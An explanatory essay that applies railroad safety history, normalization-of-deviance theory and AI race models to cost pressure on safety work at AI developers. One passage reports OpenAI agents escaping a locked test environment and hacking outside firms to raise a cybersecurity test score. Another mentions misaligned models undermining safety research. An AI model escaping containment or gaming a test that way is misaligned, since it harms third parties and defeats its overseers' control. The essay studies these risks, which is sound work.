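# Competitive cost pressure and safety procedures at AI developers, with evidence from US freight railroads

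## Freight railroads, AI developers and the pressure on their costs

Companies that do dangerous work protect people partly through procedures, meaning written rules, inspections, tests, and staff whose job is to check other employees' work. Procedures cost money and take time every day, but the accidents they prevent don't appear in the company's accounts. A company that needs to spend less or move faster may therefore cut some of them. Some cuts are harmless, because old procedures accumulate and a few of them catch nothing, but others raise the risk of disaster in steps too small to notice.

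US freight railroads have worked under competitive cost pressure for decades, and AI developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) now work under it too. Most of the large railroads adopted the same cost-cutting strategy, and they must report their accidents to a federal regulator every month, so outsiders can compare accidents before and after the change. AI developers are much younger, and a good deal of their safety work happens out of public view.

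### Who checks a freight train

More than 600 freight railroads operate in the United States, according to *Freight Rail* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Regulators classify railroads by revenue, and at the time of the report, Class I railroads were those with annual revenue of at least $900 million. In December 2021 there were seven: BNSF, Canadian National, Canadian Pacific, CSX, Kansas City Southern, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific. Together they own most of the network.

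A freight train usually has a crew of two, an engineer who drives it and a conductor who is responsible for the train and its freight. Before the train leaves the yard, a railcar mechanic known as a carman inspects the cars and repairs any defects. Other employees inspect the track, the signals and the locomotives. All of these people work for the railroad, which does its own inspections on most days because there are few government inspectors. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US regulator of railroad safety, had about 330 inspectors and 75 vacant posts in August 2022, and the states had roughly 230 more inspectors. The Class I railroads employed just under 115,000 people.

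FRA writes and enforces safety regulations. It can fine a railroad, order it to comply, or disqualify an individual. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates transport accidents and determines their probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

Federal regulations are law, while operating rules are a railroad's own written instructions on how employees must do work on and around trains. A railroad can have many operating rules that no law requires. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the official collection of federal rules, sets "minimum requirements" for operating rules and lets each railroad add stricter ones. The Federal Railroad Administration long kept that minimum low. In *Railroad Operating Rules* (2006), a proposal to raise it, the agency explained that it had mostly left the content to the industry and required only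 that railroads teach their rules and test whether employees followed them. It had trusted the railroads' interest in avoiding costly accidents, and it lacked the resources to enforce the rulebooks itself.

An accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, showed where that arrangement was weak. A Norfolk Southern crew finished work at an industrial site and left a hand-operated switch set for the side track. On January 6, 2005, the switch diverted another train onto the side track at about 47 miles per hour, and it hit the crew's parked train. A tank car broke open and released chlorine gas, which killed nine people. The crew had broken Norfolk Southern's Operating Rule 104 but no federal requirement. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) first published advice, which it credited with nearly six months' respite from such accidents. After another three serious accidents in 28 days, it issued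 an emergency order. FRA's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008) followed as a permanent regulation on the handling of equipment and switches.

A railroad can still relax rules that it had made stricter than the federal minimum, as long as they continue to meet that minimum. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the larger railroads had to file a rulebook change with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) within 30 days after issuing it, so employees might already be working under the change before FRA could read about it.

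### Precision scheduled railroading and the operating ratio

Most Class I railroads adopted a strategy called precision scheduled railroading (PSR), which has no agreed definition. GAO credits its development to E. Hunter Harrison, an executive who ran several Class I railroads, and describes it as a way to raise efficiency and cut costs. The railroads, unions and customers that GAO interviewed associated it with fewer staff, longer trains, and fewer locomotives, railcars and yards. One railroad told GAO that the share of its trains longer than 10,000 feet (nearly two miles) rose from under 3 percent in 2017 to more than 25 percent in 2021. The first Class I railroad began using PSR in 1998. Others followed between 2012 and 2019, including CSX in 2017. By 2022, all seven Class I railroads except BNSF reported having adopted it.

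Railroads often measure how well they control costs by the operating ratio, which is operating costs as a percentage of operating revenue. Suppose a railroad takes in $100 and spends $73. Its ratio is 73 percent and it keeps $27. If it cuts its spending to $62 with the same revenue, the ratio falls to 62 percent and it keeps $38. A 15 percent cut in costs has raised its profit by 41 percent. GAO puts the average ratio for Class I railroads at 73 percent in 2011 and 62 percent in 2021, and some railroads aim for 60 percent.

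Using the ratio as a target can reduce a railroad's profit. If the railroad at 73 percent accepted new freight that brought in $10 and cost $8 to carry, its profit would rise from $27 to $29, but its ratio would worsen to 73.6 percent. Managers who answer for the ratio therefore have a reason to turn the business away and look for costs to cut instead. The ratio also treats spending on an idle locomotive the same as spending on a useful inspection. An inspection might cost $1 a year and prevent an accident that would otherwise happen about once in twenty years and cost the railroad $30. Dropping the inspection would save $1 a year and add an average of $1.50 a year in accident costs, but the ratio would look better in about nineteen years out of twenty. These figures leave out any harm the accident does to people who live near the track.

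PSR seems to have intensified cost cutting that was already under way in the industry, so the fall in the operating ratio is not a measure of PSR's effect. According to GAO, the Class I average fell 12 points between 2000 and 2010, from 85 percent to 73 percent, when only one Class I railroad had adopted PSR. It fell by as much in the following decade, when most of the others adopted it. CSX began reducing its workforce in 2015, two years before it adopted PSR, and BNSF cut jobs without adopting it.

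The railroads describe PSR differently, and one of them listed "operating safely" among its five foundations in a 2016 news release. There is a decent argument for that. Most Class I railroads told GAO they had closed yards and other facilities so that workers would handle each car fewer times on its journey. Handling cars is dangerous. The Federal Railroad Administration counted 640 accidents in 2004 from mishandled equipment, switches and derails (devices that deliberately throw a runaway car off the track). Handling cars less often should leave fewer chances for mistakes, so the same closure could save money and prevent injuries.

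### What an AI developer could cut

Like track inspections at a railroad, safety procedures at an AI developer take staff and days of work, and they also take computing time. The most important ones here are:

| Procedure | What the developer does | How the developer could cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Checks a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before release | Give testers fewer days, run fewer tests, or test an unfinished version |
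| Safety framework | Publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold | Raise a threshold, or turn a promise into an aim |
| Monitoring of internal use | Watches what models do inside the company, where they write code and run experiments | Watch a smaller share of the activity, or leave alerts unread |
| Safety staff | Employs people to run tests, study failures and object to a release | Leave posts empty, or move people to product work |
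| Outside review | Lets independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine models and safety claims | Grant less access or less time, or limit what evaluators may publish |

Of the items in the table, a safety framework is the most like a railroad's rulebook, because the company writes it and can change it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a November 2026 share prospectus, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Meeting that definition would bring extra safety rules into force, which may burden the company while it competes commercially.

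Anthropic's warnings to investors suggest that monitoring internal use matters even before any customer has touched a model. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models, according to the same article. A serious case has already occurred at OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that its agents, AI models acting on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief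 executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, so a developer will sometimes accept delay for safety, at least after a serious breach.

### Rivals, investors and shortage of cash

Cost pressure here means pressure to spend less or to move faster. It can come from rivals who charge less or release sooner, from investors who want higher profits or growth, or from a shortage of cash. A company that cuts because it is short of cash may restore what it cut when money returns, but a profitable company whose investors want more has no obvious point at which to stop cutting.

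Investors were probably the main source of pressure on the railroads' costs. The railroads did face competition, since rail's share of US freight fell from 35 percent in 2011 to 27 percent in 2020, by GAO's figures. But some shippers are "captive," meaning that only one railroad serves them and trucks or barges are unavailable or too expensive, so they cannot easily leave when service gets worse. The railroads also did not need to cut costs to survive. Between 2011 and 2021, the Class I railroads' annual revenue after operating costs rose from almost $18 billion to more than $28 billion, even though they carried about 11 percent less freight, measured in ton-miles (tons times distance).

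AI developers feel pressure from rivals more sharply than railroads do. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, they wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This belief is convenient for companies because it excuses each of them from acting first, but they seem to act on it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept embedded outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own.

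Rivals also put pressure on prices. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price reductions and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The rest of its third-quarter accounts show how the three pressures can combine in one company. Revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion over the quarter, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic's operating ratio, the measure railroads use, rose from about 92 percent to 103 percent.

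Despite this loss, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its costs for more than eight such quarters without any revenue. But it was short of computing power. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice and at a high price, along with $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation program. This shortage may matter more for safety than the loss does. Tests and monitoring need computing power, as do training and serving paying customers, so a company with plenty of cash could still ration what its safety staff may use. The accounts do not show whether Anthropic did. Cash could also become tight later, because the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and can hardly meet that commitment unless revenue keeps growing.

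OpenAI is in a weaker position. In the same quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), which gives an operating ratio of about 209 percent. Anthropic's ratio was 85 percent on the same adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, though the two companies count revenue differently. OpenAI spends about two dollars for each one it earns, so it depends on investors to cover the difference. Its quarterly sales growth slowed to 18 percent in the spring, which unnerved investors ahead of its planned stock market listing, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Growth then recovered to almost 50 percent, helped by new models and what Dina, citing Bloomberg, called "aggressive price cuts".

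Anthropic filed for its own listing in October 2026, but how much power that gives investors is debatable. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argues that the company would probably have to choose between its public benefit structure and its obligations to shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this structure requires the company to balance shareholders' interests against responsible development of AI. The founders also hold a special class of shares, through which Mowshowitz thinks they will largely run the company indefinitely. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to appoint managers who would cut costs. They can still sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, it hurts employees who hold stock.

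### Drift and sensible economy

Drift is a gradual move towards less safe practice, in which each step looks reasonable when someone takes it. Sensible economy also proceeds in small, reasonable-looking steps, so the two can be hard to tell apart. FRA recently dropped a requirement to stencil markings on freight cars used only for purposes such as tourism or historical display, one of 11 changes described in Transportation Today's *FRA finalizes railroad regulatory reform efforts*. That change seems very unlikely to cause a death. Norfolk Southern's rule about resetting switches was also only a line or two long and took up time on days when nothing went wrong, but it prevented more serious harm.

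To distinguish drift from sensible cost-cutting, it may help to check whether a company studied what a procedure caught before dropping it, whether something else now catches the same faults, and whether the company ever tightens a rule when business is going well. Serious accidents are less useful by themselves because they are rare and come late. Precursors, the minor events and defects of a kind that could lead to a serious accident, may give earlier warning. In the years before the Graniteville accident, violations of the rules on equipment, switches and derails recorded by Federal Railroad Administration inspectors rose from 319 in 2000 to 2,954 in 2004. Part of that rise may only mean that inspectors were looking harder, but the agency had the figures and was already worried before the accident.

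## Theories of how cost pressure wears down safety procedures

After almost any accident, an investigator can find someone who broke a rule, as the crew at Graniteville did. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought the broken rule explained very little. People bend rules every day because written instructions never cover everything that comes up in real work, and this usually doesn't cause accidents. Civil servants can stage a strike by following every rule to the letter. Rasmussen wanted to know why ordinary rule-bending tends to become more dangerous.

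### Migration towards an unseen boundary

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes daily work as movement within three boundaries. The company fails if work crosses the economic boundary, staff have more to do than they will accept if it crosses the workload boundary, and an accident can happen if it crosses the safety boundary. Staff constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules, with no overall direction of their own. But managers favor the variations that save money, and staff favor the ones that save effort. Both pressures push work away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary. People notice the first two boundaries as they get close, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

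Dangerous work usually has several layers of protection, so that a single failure does no harm. Rasmussen argued that these layers make decay hard to see, because if a company weakens one, the others still prevent an accident. How close one department is to an accident also depends on which protections other departments have already weakened, often without its knowledge. At an AI developer, for instance, testers might accept a shorter test because they expect the monitoring team to catch bad behavior later, while the monitoring team reads fewer alerts because the testers have already passed the model.

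Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, the design of the berths and pressure on the timetable all contributed. Different people were responsible for these conditions, each trying to be cost-effective in one part of the operation, and none of them could see the whole operation. Rasmussen thought that preventing the last mistake before such an accident would achieve little, because a different mistake would probably trigger the accident later.

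Under Rasmussen's theory, some common remedies look weak. If a company adds a safety margin, people may adapt and use it up, as drivers can do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only as long as someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred to find the safety boundary, show it to the people doing the work and let them practice near it. Railroads can partly do this, since an engineer can calculate how fast a train can safely take a curve. This is harder for AI developers because nobody knows exactly which combination of abilities and missing safeguards would make a new model dangerous.

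Rasmussen's model is easier to apply after an accident than before one. It doesn't specify how fast work migrates toward the boundary of safe operation or how to measure the distance left, so almost any accident will seem to fit. Rasmussen also blamed Chernobyl and several other disasters on cost pressure in a competitive environment, although the Soviet plant had no commercial rivals. The pressures he described are probably real in most companies, but organizations can evidently keep them from causing accidents. Participants in a 1989 World Bank workshop discussed "high reliability organizations", which had adapted to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary.

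### Normalization of deviance and the Challenger O-rings

Migration could happen knowingly, or while people sincerely believed that their work was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that it had happened knowingly when she began studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA seemed to be a typical case of misconduct, she told Columbia Magazine for its article *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so the agency needed income from carrying commercial satellites, and more flights meant more income.

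The accident began in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each booster was made of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), NASA chose the contractor, Morton Thiokol, largely because it was the cheapest, although NASA's evaluators had ranked it last of four bidders on design and development. Engineers expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. A test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, and in a 1979 memo NASA engineers called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. As more damage appeared, the commission found, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

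Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) explained how competent engineers could come to accept booster damage. When a booster came back damaged, they treated the damage as a sign of increased risk and analyzed it. They found a cause that seemed specific to that flight, fixed it, and concluded from tests and calculations that the risk was acceptable. Boosters usually came back undamaged from the next few flights. When damage appeared again, the engineers judged it against the analysis they had already accepted rather than their original expectation of no damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

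Cost pressure was mostly a background influence. Engineers had doubts about the joint, but concern about cost and schedule kept them from stopping flights for the long tests that might have resolved those doubts. Following every required procedure also reassured them. People outside the group could do little to correct them because of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps knowledge in one place. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers knew about the O-rings only what the group responsible for them reported.

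On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the cold weather. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but NASA managers found errors in their hastily prepared charts. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, their managers overruled the engineers, and the company recommended launching. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people there expected a cancellation. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with O-ring damage across all the flights and found a clear relationship. Thiokol and NASA already had the data before the launch, but nobody had charted it that way.

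Vaughan contrasted this with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows that an action is harmful and does it anyway because it is profitable. The standard example is Ford, which compared in writing the cost of a safer design for its Pinto car with the value of the lives the design would save. Vaughan concluded that Challenger was a case of "mistake, not misconduct", since NASA's managers had followed the agency's own rules. Larger fines may deter a manager who weighs harm against profit, but they will do much less to deter one who sees no harm. Amoral calculators may also be rarer than people think. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. Companies might calculate more because, unlike public bodies, they answer to shareholders.

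Other investigators judged NASA's managers more harshly. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know the recent history of the O-rings and probably would not have launched if they had. It also said that NASA had played down the problem in briefings. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Feynman noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He compared NASA's confidence to that of someone reassured by surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. Vaughan replied that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her, because the engineers' analysis and the later successful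 flights had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

Vaughan may well be right that they believed it, but Feynman was right that the flights were poor evidence. The shuttle had returned safely from 24 flights before Challenger's last. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was 79 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100 percent. The safe returns therefore did little to show which estimate was correct.

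NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam fell from the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Foam had also fallen on earlier missions. According to *System Effects*, something unexpected happened on every shuttle mission, so neither burned O-rings nor falling foam stood out as a warning. NASA repeated the pattern even though it had investigated Challenger at length, which suggests that knowing about normalization is not enough to prevent it.

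### The same mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, took four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and related research and argued that all of them are present at AI developers:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success means treating the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety.
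- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from people with the authority to act on them.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens when a regulator comes to rely on the company it is supposed to check.

Researchers have illustrated these mechanisms with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small faults with informal fixes. When a valve stuck open, their instruments gave confusing readings, and they could not tell what was happening inside the reactor. Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus model, modified its old 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis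 that the federal aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues point to competition between AI companies and between the United States and China, and to developers' habit of treating good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. They also argue that safety teams work apart from the people who decide on releases, and that developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks. The last claim is the easiest to confirm because the frameworks are public. Their evidence of structural secrecy is more limited and comes largely from the public statements of researchers who resigned.

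The paper's cases can't show how often the four mechanisms lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues picked accidents that investigators had documented thoroughly, and investigators do that only after a disaster. If 100 companies had all four mechanisms and two suffered a disaster, a study of those two would find the mechanisms in both. It would find the same if 90 of the companies had suffered one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including rail. But that review looked at research applying the idea of normalization, so it was likely to find examples. Estimating how often drift leads to disaster would require following companies under similar pressure, whether or not they had accidents.

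AI developers also differ from the organizations in the case studies. Drift is probably easier at AI developers, because a worrying change in a model's behavior may be hard even to recognize, whereas an engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the damage. On the other hand, AI developers talk about catastrophic risk far more than NASA or Boeing did, and they employ many people to study it. They have also had alarming public failures, such as the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so they have less excuse for taking comfort from a clean record.

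Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could show developers learning as they go. They suggest checking what precedes changes to developers' safety frameworks. New information about safety would point to learning, while moves by competitors would point to normalizing deviance. This is a good idea but will be hard to carry out, because developers release models so often that almost any change will come soon after a rival's release, which can itself contain information about safety. Researchers would need to look at each change's direction and stated reasons as well as its date.

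### Racing against rivals

Drift can happen in an organization with no competitors. Race models explain why rivals might make it worse, even if everyone involved understands the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

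A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *es* to it, so it gains *εes*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

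*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

At that level, no team can do better by changing only its own safety. If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

When *µ* and enmity, *e*, both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to one half, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. The risk also falls when *µ* is large, because ability then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. But information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. AI developers publish test scores with most releases, so they know a good deal about how capable their rivals are.

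These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes a race that ends with a single winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It fits railroads badly because there is no prize for being the first to reach an operating ratio of 60 percent. It fits AI developers better, but they release a series of AI models and can respond to what their rivals do. The model is most useful for showing why fear of disaster may not be enough to keep a company careful, since a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster has little reason to hold back.

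Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, described the same problem in more ordinary commercial terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Each company would prefer that everyone were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. Each developer earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both cut corners and earn 2 instead of 3. A penalty of 3 for cutting corners would make being careful the better choice in every case.

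Askell and colleagues argue that factors other than penalties can make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. It helps if companies trust each other, gain more when everyone is careful, and lose less by being careful alone. It also helps if they have less to gain from cutting corners and more to lose when everyone does. Companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, so a model in which they choose only once is probably too pessimistic. The race may also be weaker than it looks, because later entrants can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. Askell and colleagues note that a company may cut corners unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences.

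### A check that the developer drops

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a safety check that delays each release, at a cost to the developer of $50 million. The check has a 1 percent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost the developer $1 billion and other people $9 billion. On average, the check therefore saves the developer $10 million per release and saves everyone, including the developer, a total of $100 million. The check is worth its cost to society as a whole but not to the developer, so the developer drops it.

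Ten releases in a row will then pass with no visible fault about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10). The developer will have saved $500 million, and anyone who defended the check will look overcautious. The manager who dropped it may have known the odds, but colleagues who arrive later and never see the calculation may believe that releases are safe without the check, so a knowing trade-off can turn into normalized deviance.

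Competition wouldn't lead to this result if courts made the developer pay for all the harm, because the check would then save it $100 million per release. If it paid for half, it would break even on the check. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that liability works badly when a company can't afford the damages. If this developer could pay only $4 billion before going bankrupt, the check would be worth only $40 million to it, and it would drop the check even if it were liable for all the harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that financial distress, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout can also lead a company to take too little care.

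Customers could also keep the check in place by paying an extra $45 million for a model that had passed it. They would need to know which models had passed, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. Customers also have less reason to pay to protect strangers, who bear much of the harm when a tank car leaks or a model helps someone attack a third party.

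Shared rules work by lowering the cost of the check. Much of the $50 million is probably sales lost to rivals during the delay. If every developer had to run the same check, fewer customers would leave, and if the cost fell below $10 million, the developer would want to run the check out of self-interest. This may be why drug companies don't compete by cutting safety, even though they gain a lot by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make carelessness expensive enough. Industries can also write their own shared rules, but these seem to need a regulator's backing. The US nuclear industry's inspection body, which has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary program, which had no such agreement.

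### What the theories predict

The theories lead to different expectations about what a company's records should contain, and so does sensible economy.

| Explanation | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Migration towards the boundary | Several safeguards weaken in small steps, and minor events become more common before a serious accident | Costs fall for years while the rate of minor events stays level |
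| Normalization of deviance | Limits loosen after something goes wrong, the paperwork is in order, and objectors have to prove danger | An unexpected fault leads the company to stop work or tighten a limit |
| Knowing trade-off | Documents weigh harm against cost, and care improves when penalties rise | Managers sincerely believed that the work was safe |
| Racing | Cuts follow rivals' moves and go deepest when rivals are close | Companies without close rivals cut just as much |
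| Sensible economy | The company studies a check before dropping it, and some rules get stricter | The faults that the check used to catch become more common |

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. If a railroad with captive customers cut its inspections, that would be poor evidence for racing, but investors could still have pushed the railroad towards the boundary of safe operation.

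A long period without a disaster is consistent with every row of the table. In the invented example, the developer would have to make 69 releases without the check before it was more likely than not to have had at least one serious fault.

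## Statistical studies of financial pressure and workplace injuries

Disasters are too rare for anyone to measure how much cost pressure raises a single company's risk, but workplace injuries are common enough to count. US law requires many employers to log every injury that needs more than first aid, and economists have matched these logs to companies' financial accounts. Their studies avoid the main weakness of case studies like Vaughan's because they cover hundreds or thousands of firms, whether or not those firms had a disaster.

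### Debt and cash shortfalls

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed US firms between 2002 and 2009. These workplaces had about 4 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Cohn and Wardlaw suspected that firms short of money would cut safety spending early, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to prove. Debt can leave a firm short of money, since interest uses up cash and owing a lot makes it harder to borrow more.

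Firms with a lot of debt also differ from other firms in ways that affect safety. Heavy machinery, for example, is dangerous and makes good collateral for loans. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself over time, using the 7,918 that had records for more than one year, and adjusted for trends in its industry and state. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6 percent the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Injuries didn't predict later debt, so the cost of the injuries probably hadn't caused the debt. Low cash was also linked to injuries, but that link disappeared when they compared workplaces with themselves.

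Even this comparison could mislead, because a new manager might borrow more and neglect safety in the same year. Ideally, researchers would give money to one of two identical firms and see what happened. Cohn and Wardlaw found three events that came fairly close:

- In 2004, a new law let firms bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Firms with foreign profits received a windfall that similar firms without them did not.
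- Lending froze in late 2007. Firms with a lot of debt due in the next year had to find cash that other firms didn't need.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008 and then fell. This changed how much cash oil companies had to spend on their other businesses.

Injury rates fell after windfalls and rose after shortfalls. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that a change in cash flow worth about 15 percent of a firm's assets would change its injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. They extrapolated these figures from smaller events. The tax holiday, for example, cut injuries by only about 2.4 percent. The oil comparison included only 19 oil companies, and the firms hit hardest by the credit freeze were already on a different injury trend from the others. The tax holiday is the best of the three tests because both groups had almost identical trends beforehand. The agreement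 among the three tests is fairly persuasive because each involved different firms.

*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?*, a 2018 draft, examines 33 changes in state corporate taxes between 2002 and 2011. Injuries rose by 6 percent after tax increases, or by 9.4 percent in a comparison with workplaces just across the state border, but tax cuts made no difference. If that is right, a company that cuts back on safety when cash is short may not restore it when the money returns. But the rise in injuries seems too large to result from tax increases that averaged only 0.8 percentage points.

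### Quarterly earnings forecasts

Investors can also put pressure on a firm even when it has plenty of cash. Analysts forecast a listed company's earnings each quarter, and its share price may drop if it earns less than they forecast. eBay's shares fell 22 percent when it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*.

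*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines workplace injuries at firms that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents. These firms are more likely to have taken special steps to meet the forecast, such as delaying spending. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher when a firm had just met its forecast, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at these firms, compared with 3.69 at the other firms.

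Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a broad measure of discretionary spending. Among firms that had only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where this spending was unusually low and where each employee produced more. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and where the firm depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers who knowingly trade safety for profit would be expected to take more care when injuries cost the firm more. Caskey and Ozel thought it more likely that managers lose sight of safety while chasing a target and pay more attention to it when injuries would cost more, but their data fit both explanations.

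A firm that missed its forecast by one cent was probably under as much pressure as one that just met it. The study therefore seems to measure what firms do to reach a target rather than the pressure itself. A busy quarter could also raise both earnings and injuries.

Caskey and Ozel left out regulated industries because outside agencies already oversee their operations. Their data came from a survey by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. The survey didn't cover employers whose safety another federal agency regulates, so it probably missed most railroad work. AI developers have no US regulator comparable to the Federal Railroad Administration, so in this respect they are more like the firms in the sample than railroads are.

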